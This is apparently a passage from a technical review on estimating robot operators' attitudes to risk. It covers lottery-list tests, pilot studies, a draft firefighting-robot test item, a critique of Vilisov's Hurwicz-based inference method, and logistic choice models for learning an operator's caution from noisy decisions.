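A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and switches to B in row 5, where B's average overtakes A's. Someone who switches later is risk-averse. To see where the ranges come from, take a person who chooses A in row 6 and B in row 7. The choice in row 6 means that

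0.6 × 2^r + 0.4 × 1.6^r is more than 0.6 × 3.85^r + 0.4 × 0.1^r

which is true when r is below 0.59. The choice in row 7 gives the reverse inequality with 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, and that is true when r is above 0.32. So r lies between the two. (When r is negative, the utility is x^r divided by r, so that more money is still better. At zero it is the logarithm.)

The boundary between four and five safe choices, 0.85, is also roughly the value at which an operator in the previous section's example stops sending the robot. If attitudes to money carried over to firefighting, anyone who made five or more safe choices would hold the robot back.

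But r doesn't even carry over from small sums to large ones. With u(x) = x^r, multiplying every payoff by 20 shouldn't change the row where a person switches. In Holt and Laury's experiment, about two thirds of people made more than four safe choices at the original stakes, and about four fifths did so when the stakes were 20 times higher and actually paid. People had always faced the low stakes first, which might have affected their later choices, so in a follow-up Holt and Laury (2005) gave each student only one list. The average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 when the larger sums were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were hypothetical. Operators who answer questions about a few dollars, or about imaginary thousands, may therefore seem less cautious than they would be with a real and expensive robot.

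The list also takes some effort to understand. In the first low-stakes round, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, which no single value of r can explain. Holt and Laury counted everyone's safe choices regardless, which is sensible when a participant makes one or two slips but a poor method when someone has misunderstood the task.

Operators who misunderstand a test may also appear cautious. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students make risky choices, practise for 24 unpaid rounds with a die, and then choose again. With price lists (lists of paired lotteries like Holt and Laury's), students who made more errors recording results or payoffs during practice made more safe choices at the end, even after allowing for their first choices. The difference was small, at about 0.07 of a safe choice per error. Comparing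 students who made errors with those who made none showed a statistically significant shift towards caution only for a list with 20 rows. A simpler test, in which students picked one gamble from five or six, showed no link between errors and caution. It is unclear whether confusion makes people choose the safe option or cautious people happen to make more errors. Either way, the remedy is to check that operators understand the list before scoring it.

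The simpler test, however, can't distinguish risk-neutral people from risk seekers. In the version that Crosetto and Filippin used, people choose one of five gambles, each decided by the equivalent of a coin toss: 4 euros either way, 6 or 3, 8 or 2, 10 or 1, and 12 or 0. The average payoff rises from 4 euros in the first gamble to 6 in the last, so risk-neutral people and risk seekers both choose the last. Their estimates also varied greatly from one lottery test to another, a problem discussed in the later section on validity.

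### Choices set in the operator's own work

Pilots have taken tests of this kind for decades. Hunter built separate measures of risk perception and risk tolerance (how much risk someone will accept in pursuit of a goal) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The participants were visitors to an FAA-sponsored website. Of the 642 pilots who completed at least one exercise, 402 completed them all.

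For risk perception, the pilots rated situations from 1 to 100. Seventeen situations involved another pilot, and for 26 the pilots had to imagine doing something themselves the next day. Cruising in good weather with plenty of fuel got an average rating of 25, and flying up a narrowing valley into cloud got 97.

Three exercises measured the pilots' risk tolerance. In one, pilots chose aircraft from a set of ten, knowing that one was defective. Each safe flight earned points, choosing the defective aircraft lost all the round's points, and the pilot could stop at any time. If every flight is worth the same, a pilot trying only to maximize the average score would stop after five. The pilots averaged 4.8 flights in the last two rounds. In the other two exercises, they chose between a short route past a hazard and a longer one around it. One hazard was a pair of thunderstorms with a gap between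 them, and the other was a mountain pass where cloud was closing in.

Perception and tolerance were only weakly related. Pilots who rated bad weather as riskier took slightly fewer risks with it in the exercises, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.20 in size. Only 4% of the pilots reported an accident in the previous two years, so Hunter counted hazardous events instead, such as running seriously low on fuel. None of the tolerance scores was related to this count. Pilots who saw less risk in bad weather reported more hazardous events, but the correlation shrank from −0.20 to −0.12 after Hunter allowed for their flying time and their ratings of everyday risks.

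Hunter concluded that hazardous flying goes with misperceiving risk rather than tolerating it. The tolerance exercises are too weak to settle this, because the hazard exercises did not tell pilots the chance of trouble. In the storm exercise, for example, Hunter had set the software to produce turbulence in the narrow gaps during the first ten flights and none during the second ten. The share of pilots willing to fly through the narrowest gap, which was 5 miles wide, fell from 22.5% in the first ten flights to 5.4% in the second ten. Their attitude to risk had probably not changed in a few minutes, but the turbulence in the first ten flights had given them good reason to change their beliefs about narrow gaps.

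Knecht and Frazier did tell pilots the odds of damage. Thirty pilots recruited at a flight school drew two flight paths on each of three maps, which showed weather as coloured patches. For one path, fuel cost its normal price and they were in no hurry. For the other, fuel cost twice as much and they were late for something important. A scale beside each map gave the odds of significant damage to the aircraft for each colour. Only these odds differed between the maps. The lightest green meant 1 in 512 on the most dangerous map, 1 in 2,560 on the middle one and 1 in 12,800 on the safest.

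Each path yielded two numbers, its length and the highest risk it crossed. A short path through high-risk weather indicates high risk tolerance. Knecht and Frazier did not combine the two numbers into one score because they overlapped only partly. As expected, participants took more risk when given the stronger motive. On the most dangerous page, the average path shrank from 27.2 to 23.6 centimetres, and the average highest risk crossed tripled from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 300.

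A pilot with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 1,000, should have chosen different colours on different pages, but most pilots did not. When not in a hurry, one pilot stayed within white and the lightest green on every page, and so accepted a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 on the safest page (the odds for clear air) and up to 1 in 512 on the most dangerous one. Only one pilot wrote down a limit. Knecht and Frazier suspect that years of traffic lights and weather radar had taught the others that green is safe. So printing the odds is not enough to hold pilots' beliefs about the risk fixed. An interface for robot operators should use red, yellow and green only for their usual meanings.

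Jiang and Wang came closest to a test for people who work with robots. Their screen shows the warehouse choice between robot and human from the previous section, with bars for the costs and probabilities and the average cost of each option. Participants rate how well each of three statements fits: that they prefer the robot, that they prefer the human, and that they like both equally. The software then changes the robot's chance of success until they like both equally. It approaches this point from above and from below and averages the two results, because people tend to stop too close to where they started.

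The balance point shows how much larger regrets outweigh smaller ones. Suppose a dropped item costs 10 and using the human costs 4. Choosing the robot then saves 4 if it succeeds and costs an extra 6 if it fails. Someone who weighs these differences in proportion to their size is indifferent when the robot succeeds 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. If a participant is indifferent only at 70%, and doesn't overweight or underweight that probability, the difference of 6 must count for 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as much as the difference of 4, rather than 1.5 times. Repeating the test with other costs gives the whole curve.

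The test took each person about an hour and a half and consisted of 100 problems. The fitted models predicted 77% of the choices in a separate set of problems. This compares well with the students' own consistency, since they gave the same answer only 72% of the time when asked a second time. However, there were only 12 students, and each received a flat $10, so none of the costs in the problems was real to them.

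### A draft item for robot operators

Here is an item that borrows the stated odds from Knecht and Frazier and the rising probability from Holt and Laury:

> A fire is burning in a building that people cannot enter. If you hold the working robot back for one more inspection, it will put out 4 square metres of fire. If you send it now, it will either find the fire and put out 10 square metres, or miss it and put out none. In tests of this exact situation, 65 of every 100 robots found the fire. The robot drives itself and comes back undamaged either way. Nobody will judge you by the result. Do you hold it back or send it now?

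The item gives the figure of 65 to fix the operator's belief. "The robot drives itself" removes differences in skill, and the last two statements remove the penalty for a lost robot or an unlucky decision. The tester repeats the item with figures from 25 to 95, in steps of 10, and notes the figure at which the operator switches from holding to sending.

Scoring is easy because one outcome is zero. If p is the robot's chance of finding the fire, an operator who maximises expected utility sends it when p × 10^r is more than 4^r, so the tipping point is r = ln p / ln 0.4. For the CVaR share, the tipping point is (1 − p)/0.6. For loss aversion L, with the certain 4 as the reference point, it is 1.5p/(1 − p). The table gives the resulting ranges.

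| Holds at | Sends at | r | CVaR share | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 1.15 to 1.51 | none fits | 0.50 to 0.81 |
| 35 | 45 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 92% to 100% | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| 45 | 55 | 0.65 to 0.87 | 75% to 92% | 1.23 to 1.83 |
| 55 | 65 | 0.47 to 0.65 | 58% to 75% | 1.83 to 2.79 |
| 65 | 75 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 42% to 58% | 2.79 to 4.50 |
| 75 | 85 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 25% to 42% | 4.50 to 8.50 |
| 85 | 95 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 8% to 25% | 8.50 to 28.5 |

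A risk-neutral operator switches between 35 and 45, because the averages are equal at 40. The ranges hold for this item only.

An operator who follows the Hurwicz criterion never switches, since the worst and best outcomes are always 0 and 10. The questions can measure this operator's caution weight λ if they leave out the test results and vary the certain amount instead. Someone who holds the robot back for a certain 4 square metres but sends it when the certain amount is 3 has a λ between 0.6 and 0.7.

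Operators may not believe the stated figure, so it helps to ask them afterwards how many of 100 robots they would expect to find the fire. If they answer 40 when the stated figure was 65, their caution comes at least partly from disbelief.

The item's wording also matters, because it describes gains and people often treat losses differently. In a working paper, Laury reports that with hypothetical payoffs, more than half of the people who were risk-averse about gains became risk-seeking about losses, though this was much less common with real money. An item about how much of the building burns down could therefore make the same operator seem more willing to take risks. The tester should choose the wording that matches how the operator's team reports its results, and use it throughout.

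### Payment, and reasons to fake

To make choices count, Holt and Laury used a common method in which people answer every row and then play one row, picked at random, for money. This costs little and gives people a reason to take each row seriously. The robot item could work the same way, with a fixed payment per square metre. But no employer will risk the price of a robot on a questionnaire, so the largest stakes have to be hypothetical. Large hypothetical stakes did not make Holt and Laury's students more cautious, as large real ones did, so an estimate from such a test needs checking against decisions on real missions.

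Prizes for the highest scores are a bad idea because they encourage gambling. Hunter entered pilots who scored in the top 10% on the tolerance exercises in a draw for a satellite navigation receiver. A cautious pilot with a good average wins nothing in a contest like that. Some pilots told Hunter that they didn't care about the prizes, so the scores also reflect how much each pilot wanted one.

Faking is a bigger worry when a job depends on the answer. Anyone applying to inspect nuclear plants can guess which end of a 0-to-10 risk scale the employer prefers. Playing lotteries for real money hardly helps. An applicant who would naturally make four safe choices in Holt and Laury's list might make eight to look cautious. The average payoffs of the four extra safe choices are $0.18, $0.51, $0.85 and $1.18 below those of the risky options, a total of $2.72. Only one of the ten rows is played,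 so faking costs the applicant 27 cents on average. At 90 times the stakes, the highest Holt and Laury tried, it would still cost only about $24.

Knecht and Frazier had the opposite concern, that pilots would exaggerate their bravery. They promised that the answers "will never be entered into your airmen record", and they compared each pilot's paths only with that pilot's other paths, so that a constant amount of bravado would cancel out. They warn that it doesn't cancel out when measuring one person's absolute level of risk tolerance, which is what a robot's risk setting needs. An employer also can't credibly promise job applicants that it will ignore their answers. These tests are better suited to tailoring advice for operators who already have the job, because those operators gain from answering honestly, provided the results are kept from whoever decides on promotions.

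### How many items

One item is too few, because a single answer contains a lot of chance. If the items all measure the same thing and have an average correlation of c with each other, then the reliability of a score from n items (the share of the differences between people that is not random error) is

n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

The average correlation between items, c, was between 0.26 and 0.38 in Hunter's two perception scales and two weather exercises. At those values, a test needs 7 to 12 items to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target in research, and 15 to 26 to reach 0.9, which testers often want before making decisions about individuals. The five questions that Meng and colleagues asked remote drivers would reach only 0.64 to 0.75 at the same correlations.

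A list counts as one item here, because its eight or ten rows produce a single switching point. Twelve versions of the robot list would require 96 choices, about as many as Jiang and Wang's students made in an hour and a half. The tester can shorten this by starting near the middle of each list and halving the remaining range with every answer, which finds the switching point in three or four questions. But this can miss the inconsistent answers that reveal a confused operator, so it makes sense to give the first list or two in full.

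The versions should differ in the guaranteed amount and in the situation, such as a gas leak or a search for victims. New questionnaire items may not correlate with one another, even if each looks reasonable. *DOSPERT+M* added medical risks to the DOSPERT scale and tested them on 344 people. The likelihood ratings for the new items correlated poorly with one another, and the medical scores were only weakly related to those for health and safety. Researchers who write items about robots should therefore test more than they need and drop those that don't correlate with the rest.

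## Working back from decisions: the Hurwicz method step by step

Decisions that operators have already made on missions have advantages over test answers because the stakes were real and nobody had asked the operators to describe or demonstrate their caution. The drawback is that someone has to work back from the decisions to the attitude that would have produced them, which is an inverse problem. Vilisov solves it with the Hurwicz criterion, which gives a caution weight λ (the higher, the more cautious). Both the method and the arithmetic that shows its weaknesses are simple enough to do on paper.

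### The decision tree

The tree has three levels. First, an inspection finds the site in one of four states: a (no work for the robot) or b, c or d (increasing amounts of work). Next, the operator either holds the working robot back (0) or sends it (1), except in state a, where the operator has no decision to make. Finally, the site turns out to be in one of the same four states, which may differ from the inspection result, and the operator receives a payoff.

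| Inspection finds | Hold | Send, site is in a | Send, site is in b | Send, site is in c | Send, site is in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| d | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The last row is the choice that served earlier to compare the formal models. In state b, sending never pays more than holding.

A strategy fixes the decision in every state. It is written as three digits, for states b, c and d in that order, so 010 means "send only in state c". With two options in each of three states, there are eight strategies.

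The next step is to list every payoff that a strategy can bring. There are twelve combinations, because the inspection can find three states that call for a decision and the site can then turn out to be in any of four. For 010, the payoffs are 4, 4, 4 and 4 after b, then 3, 5, 6 and 8 after c, and 4, 4, 4 and 4 after d. (Vilisov's own table has a slip in the row for 001, where holding pays 3 instead of 4. It doesn't affect any of the scores.)

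### From strategies to λ

The Hurwicz criterion uses only the worst and best payoffs of each strategy. For strategy 010 these are 3 and 8, so the score is 3λ + 8(1 − λ), or 8 − 5λ. The last column of the table shows the values of λ for which each strategy has the highest score.

| Strategy | Worst | Best | Score | Highest when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (never send) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 to 1 |
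| 010 (send in c) | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5λ | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 001, 011, 101, 111 (all those that send in d) | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10λ | 0 to 0.4 |
| 110 (send in b and c) | 1 | 8 | 8 − 7λ | never |
| 100 (send in b) | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3λ | never |

Vilisov calculates the scores at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 and notes the winner each time, instead of solving for these ranges. At 0.5, for example, 010 scores 5.5, the strategies that send in d score 5, and never sending scores 4. The estimate of an operator's λ is the set of values at which the strategy the operator follows wins.

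A sensible operator might send the robot to a moderate amount of work but hold it back from a large amount because of the spread of the payoffs. In state c the robot always earns at least 3, but in state d it may earn nothing.

### Fifteen simulated decisions

Vilisov demonstrates the method on a simulated operator with a λ of 0.7. The probabilities of a, b, c and d are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, both at the inspection and afterwards.

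| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection finds | b | b | d | c | b | b | b | b | c | b | b | c | d | c | d |
| Sent (1) or held (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Site turns out to be in | c | a | d | d | c | c | a | b | a | c | b | a | c | d | b |
| Payoff | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

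The operator held the robot back all eight times in state b and all three times in state d, and sent it all four times in state c. This is strategy 010, which in Vilisov's calculation is the best choice when λ is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The reported estimate is therefore that λ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, a range that includes the true value.

This shows little more than that the arithmetic can be reversed, because Vilisov used the Hurwicz criterion both to produce the decisions and to analyse them. A real operator may not follow the criterion at all.

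### Errors in the example

The true interval for λ is twice as wide as the reported one. Strategy 010 scores higher than the strategies that send in d once λ exceeds 0.4, where 8 − 5λ = 10 − 10λ. It scores lower than never sending once λ exceeds 0.8, where 8 − 5λ = 4. The reported interval is narrower because Vilisov's table uses steps of 0.1 and lists the other strategy at exactly 0.4 and 0.8, where two scores are equal. So 15 perfectly consistent decisions can't distinguish an operator with a λ of 0.42, who leans towards optimism, from one with a λ of 0.78, who is very cautious.

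The method is even less informative about optimists. All four strategies that send the robot in state d have the same worst and best payoffs, so their scores are equal at every λ. Vilisov's table lists only 001 as the best strategy at low λ, but an operator who sends the robot in every state would get the same estimate, even though sending in state b can't improve on holding. The eight strategies lead to only three possible estimates, and two of the strategies (100 and 110) lead to no estimate because no λ makes them the best choice.

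The method also classifies a risk-neutral operator as an optimist. At the stated probabilities, sending earns an average of 2.2 in state b, 5.0 in state c and 4.3 in state d, while holding earns 4. Someone who cares only about the average therefore plays 011. The method assigns them a λ of 0.4 or less, which a designer could mistake for a taste for risk.

The last error concerns how well the simulated operator did. Vilisov concludes that an operator who keeps to 010 will receive five units on average. The 15 payoffs add up to 66, which is an average of 4.4. The long-run average is almost the same, 4.43, because only three in seven decisions arise in state c. Five is the average from sending in state c alone. (It is also the Hurwicz score of 010 at λ = 0.6, which is not an average of anything the operator receives.)

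This error matters because Vilisov wants to copy an operator's λ only if the results are good enough for experts to approve. In the same 15 cases, an operator who also sent the robot in state d would have earned 10, 7 and 4 there instead of three 4s, and would have averaged 5.0. That average is partly luck, since this strategy, 011, averages only 4.47 in the long run. Still, the example treats the operator's decisions as "good" when a slightly bolder strategy would have done better.

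### Whole plans or separate decisions

The method's most important assumption is that the operator compares complete plans before the inspection, picks the best and then sticks to it. The method needs this assumption because it scores whole strategies. *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with an Insurance Demand Illustration* calls it "root dictatorship", because the decision at the root of the tree fixes all the later ones. But an operator could instead wait for the inspection and apply the criterion only to the state it finds.

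Both ways of planning lead to the same decisions under expected utility, but they may not under the Hurwicz criterion. For an operator with a λ of 0.5, plan 010 scores 5.5 and plan 011 scores 5, so the operator plans to hold the robot back in state d. But if the inspection then finds state d, holding scores 4 and sending scores 5, so the operator sends the robot after all.

The reversal happens because the plan includes payoffs from states that the inspection later rules out. In the plan, sending in state d raises the best payoff only from 8 to 10, since state c already has a payoff of 8, and lowers the worst from 3 to 0. Once the inspection rules out state c, sending raises the best payoff from 4 to 10 and lowers the worst from 4 to 0, so the gain is much larger relative to the loss.

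For an operator who decides state by state, each state has its own tipping point:

λ = (best payoff from sending − payoff from holding) / (best payoff from sending − worst payoff from sending)

The operator sends when their λ is below this value. It is 4/5 = 0.8 in state c and 6/10 = 0.6 in state d. In state b it is zero, so hardly anyone sends there. The same behaviour can therefore imply different values of λ:

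| Observed strategy | λ if the operator plans ahead | λ if the operator decides state by state |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 010 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 011 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 001 or 101 | 0 to 0.4 | none fits |

The operator with λ = 0.5 who decides state by state plays 011, so Vilisov's method would put their λ at 0.4 or less. This problem doesn't show up in the example because at λ = 0.7 both kinds of operator play 010.

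The same conflict can arise in other decision trees. *Sequential decision making under uncertainty* (Fargier and Guillaume, 2018) shows that the Hurwicz criterion, applied to whole strategies, can violate two properties that people usually want from a decision rule. Dynamic consistency means that the best decision at each point, once it is reached, is the one the best plan prescribed. Consequentialism means that a decision depends only on what can still happen.

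A small decision tree in *Deciding under ignorance* (Dubois, Fargier and colleagues, 2015) shows how common the reversals can be. Chance leads a person to one of two decisions. In the first, one option pays 10 or 20 and the other pays 2 or 25. In the second, one option pays 1 or 19 and the other pays 0 or 24. Whatever the person's λ, no plan scores higher than taking "2 or 25" in the first decision and "1 or 19" in the second. But anyone with a λ between 0.38 and 0.83 will want to depart from this plan at whichever decision they reach. Dubois and colleagues conclude that sticking to the plan is not always psychologically acceptable.

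### How people plan in experiments

Economists have tested how people plan when they don't know the probabilities, though not with robot operators. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had 157 people in a Rotterdam laboratory bet on the colour of a card. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card's number was odd and one if it was even. They then learned whether the number was odd or even and bet again. About a third were averse to unknown probabilities, and most of these chose afresh once they knew. Violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism.

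*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) comes closer to the Hurwicz criterion because its model gives weight to both the worst and the best case. In 60 problems, 58 people divided tokens among three colours of ball tumbling in a transparent machine. They then learned one colour that had not come up and could divide the remaining tokens again. About half behaved as expected utility predicts. Most of the others anticipated their later choices and planned around them, and very few made a plan and stuck to it.

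However, Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, found many more people who kept to a plan. They classified 36% of 58 paid economics students as keeping to a plan, 57% as following expected utility, 5% as short-sighted and 2% (one student) as planning around later choices. The last figure is probably too low, because expected utility and planning around later choices fitted most students almost equally well, and the classification favoured expected utility for having fewer parameters.

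So Vilisov's assumption may describe anything from a small minority to about a third of people, and the people studied were mostly students dividing small sums of money. It makes more sense to choose the assumption based on how the team works. If the team agrees before the mission when to send the robot, and then follows that rule, the plan-ahead column is appropriate. If the operator decides on the spot, the state-by-state column is the better default. When nobody knows which applies, the range has to cover both columns, so an operator who plays 011 could have any λ from 0 to 0.6.

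Fargier and Guillaume avoid the choice by replacing λ with a minimum acceptable result, e. An option's score is its worst payoff if that is below e, and its best payoff otherwise. In Vilisov's tree, an operator with an e of 2 plays 010 under either way of planning, and anyone who plays 010 has an e above 0 and no higher than 3. This number is also easier to explain to an operator than a caution weight. But the rule is crude, since an operator with an e of 2 would choose a certain 4 over any option that might pay less than 2, however large that option's best payoff.

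### What the method offers

Despite these problems, the method has advantages. It needs no probabilities, which rescue teams seldom have, and operators don't have to fill in a questionnaire or spend an afternoon on a choice test. The computation is trivial for a small tree. The number of strategies doubles with each extra state, reaching 1,024 for ten states, but the state-by-state version needs only one tipping point per state.

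Some people may ignore probabilities, as the Hurwicz criterion does. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction (2025)* reports a pilot study with a robot that either assisted participants or disturbed them, with a fixed probability of each. Some participants adjusted their behaviour to the probability of a disturbance, while others stayed cautious throughout. The Hurwicz criterion could describe the cautious participants, but not those who adjusted.

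Nobody appears to have published a field test of the method. Vilisov (2015), in *Learning Mobile Robot Based on Adaptive Controlled Markov Chains*, had already proposed a related way to train a robot on its operator's preferences, also with simulated data. Meng and colleagues (2026) measured their remote drivers' caution with a questionnaire rather than inferring it from the drivers' decisions. They added up five answers to get a score from 5 (conservative) to 25 (efficiency-oriented).

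### What a real application would need

The analysis has to use the payoffs the operator has in mind. Suppose an operator thinks that holding the robot back is worth 5 rather than 4, perhaps because another inspection makes the next attempt safer. Deciding state by state, this operator plays 010 if their λ is between 0.5 and 0.6. An analyst who used the official 4 would report a λ between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that meets the correct one only at 0.6. So before analysing any decisions, it is worth asking operators how much they value each result and what they consider the worst and best realistic outcomes.

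The payoff for holding is particularly hard to set. In Vilisov's description of rescue work, an operator who holds faces the same choice again after another inspection, but in the tree, holding ends the decision process with a payoff of 4. Dubois and colleagues suggest working backwards from the last decision and treating the score of each later choice as a certain payoff. The value of holding would then depend on λ, because a cautious operator expects less from the next round than an optimist does.

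Sometimes the operator knows the odds from experience but the analyst doesn't. Ignoring probabilities then discards information the operator uses. *Modeling Risky Choices in Unknown Environments (2021)* proposes a framework for such cases, such as when a skilled player makes choices in a digital game. The framework learns from the player's choices and their outcomes, and has one component for the environment and another for the player's attitude to risk.

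The states also have to separate neighbouring values of λ. If an operator plays 010 and decides state by state, more decisions in states b, c and d will not narrow the range of 0.6 to 0.8. A new state in which sending yields between 1 and 11 would split it, because its tipping point is (11 − 4)/(11 − 1) = 0.7. An analyst who wants to know λ to within a tenth needs tipping points at every tenth of the scale, and can easily check before collecting data whether the missions are likely to include them.

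Decisions that are obvious to everyone reveal nothing about an operator's attitude to risk. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so the decision doesn't show how an official weighs freedom against public health. A decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test is much more informative. In Vilisov's example, the eight decisions in state b are similarly obvious, so only seven of the 15 are useful.

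Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/(p × ε), where ε is the acceptable error and p measures how densely the cases cluster around the person's tipping point. Their proof covers people who weigh two kinds of mistake by probability, but the same reasoning applies to λ. Suppose the tipping points of successive decisions are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the operator always chooses according to λ. It then takes about 36 decisions to be 95% sure of having a tipping point within 0.1 of the operator's λ on each side, and about 72 for 0.05. If half the decisions are as obvious as those in state b, both numbers double. Real operators also contradict themselves and differ in what they believe about the site, which raises the numbers further.

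Each state also has to come up often enough. State d accounts for one in seven decisions in Vilisov's simulation, so a run of 15 has about a 10% chance of not including it. Without state d, an operator who sends in state c and holds in state b could have any λ below 0.8.

A simulator makes this easier. Jiang and colleagues recorded their robot's run through the tunnels in advance, so every participant saw the same events until they intervened. An analyst could record a few dozen inspections with well-chosen payoffs and show them to every operator, so that operators' decisions would not differ because they had seen different sites. However, the stakes would no longer be real, and real stakes are one of the main reasons for observing decisions.

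## Estimating an attitude from inconsistent behaviour

Vilisov's simulated operator made the same decision every time an inspection found the same state, but a real operator may hold the robot back one day and send it the next in what looks like the same situation. No caution weight λ in the Hurwicz method makes both decisions right unless the two options tie exactly. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) lists some reasons for such inconsistency: people get tired, know their own preferences only vaguely, or face two options that are almost equally good. A statistical model allows for inconsistent decisions by predicting how likely each one is.

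### The logistic choice rule

The usual model is the logistic choice rule:

probability of sending = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × D))

D is the score of sending minus the score of holding, under whichever formula describes the operator's attitude. The choice sensitivity s determines how strongly the decision depends on D. An operator with s = 0 chooses either option with equal probability, while one with a very large s nearly always chooses the option with the higher score. In between, operators often choose the lower-scoring option when the scores are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

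Jeon, Milli and Dragan justify the logistic rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). If we know only how well a person's choices turn out on average, the logistic rule matches that average without adding any further assumptions about the person.

To estimate λ by Bayesian updating, the analyst starts with a probability for each candidate value. After each decision by the operator, the analyst multiplies each probability by the chance that an operator with that λ would have made that decision, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

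### Three refusals

In state d of Vilisov's tree, sending scores 10 − 10λ and holding scores 4, so D is 6 − 10λ. An analyst might consider λ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely, then see the operator hold the robot back three times in a row.

| λ | D | One refusal, s = 1 | Three refusals, s = 1 | Final probability, s = 1 | One refusal, s = 0.2 | Three refusals, s = 0.2 | Final probability, s = 0.2 |
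|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.0006% | under 0.01% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 1.9% | 3% | 45.0% | 9.1% | 27% |
| 0.8 | −2 | 88.1% | 68.3% | 97% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 64% |

With a sensitivity of 1, the analyst is almost certain that the operator is very cautious. With a sensitivity of 0.2, there is still more than one chance in three that the operator isn't very cautious, and it would take twelve refusals in a row to reach 97% certainty that they are. The operator's decisions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how noisy the analyst assumed the operator to be before seeing any data.

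The sensitivity also depends on the units of the payoffs. Converting them from square metres to square feet makes every D almost eleven times larger, so a sensitivity of 1 then describes a far more consistent operator. No default value is therefore neutral. Yet *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier work often left the parameter out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave it some other fixed value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard methods for learning from people's preferences still treat it as fixed.

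### Finding the sensitivity

If the sensitivity has to be guessed, a low guess is safer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person never makes mistakes, their true goals remain among the best explanations of their choices at any assumed sensitivity. When the person does make a mistake, its modelled probability under their true goals falls exponentially as the assumed sensitivity rises. In the robot example, if an operator with a λ of 0.2 holds the robot back by accident, the model gives that choice a 1.8% chance at s = 1 but only about two in a billion at s = 5, where a single slip would all but rule out the operator's true λ.

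One protection is to assume that people sometimes choose completely at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which they do so 10% of the time and follow the logistic rule otherwise. With two options, the operator then has at least a 5% chance of choosing either one, whatever their λ.

It is better to measure the sensitivity. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal and estimated from their choices how noisy those choices were. In a study where seven users guided a simulated agent across a grid, this improved the inference from demonstrations, which a slippery control interface had made difficult. It made no difference for simple comparisons, because users made hardly any mistakes in them. A robot team could offer operators a choice between a certain 5 and a certain 4, where attitude to risk is irrelevant. An operator who takes the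 5 in 73% of cases has a sensitivity of 1. But operators may well be noisier in risky choices, which are harder, so this estimate is probably an upper limit on their sensitivity in those choices.

The analyst can also estimate λ and s together from mission decisions, as long as the decisions come from more than one state. Suppose an operator sends the robot in 80% of the decisions in state c, where D is 4 − 5λ, and in 30% of those in state d. Turning the logistic rule around gives

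s × (4 − 5λ) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

s × (6 − 10λ) = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

The solution is λ ≈ 0.65 and a sensitivity of s ≈ 1.8. State d alone would not have determined both values, because λ = 0.7 with s = 0.85 and λ = 0.9 with s = 0.28 both predict 30% there. The payoffs must also be known, because doubling them all and halving the sensitivity changes no prediction. This is why the survey says that the sensitivity can't be identified without a known goal for calibration.

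### Random choices can look like an attitude

An analyst who ignores noise altogether will mistake some of it for an attitude to risk. Imagine an operator who tosses a coin in each of Vilisov's three states and then sticks to the result. Four of the eight possible strategies send the robot in state d, and Vilisov's method assigns all four a λ of 0.4 or less. So the operator has a 50% chance of looking like an optimist and only a 12.5% chance of looking very cautious. (Another 12.5% fall in the middle, and the remaining strategies fit no λ.)

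Research on lotteries has the same problem. Some studies found that people with lower cognitive ability take more risks, and others found that they take fewer. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. Their explanation is that people with lower ability make more errors, and that most tasks make random choices look like risk seeking.

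The direction in which random answers bias the estimate depends on the test. In Holt and Laury's list, someone who answers by tossing a coin makes five safe choices out of ten on average, while a risk-neutral person makes four. Random answers make a risk-neutral person look cautious, but they make a cautious person, who might make seven safe choices, look less cautious. Before using any test or set of missions, it is worth working out what estimate random answers would give. If tired operators' estimates drift towards that value at the end of a shift, the likely cause is fatigue and not a change of attitude.

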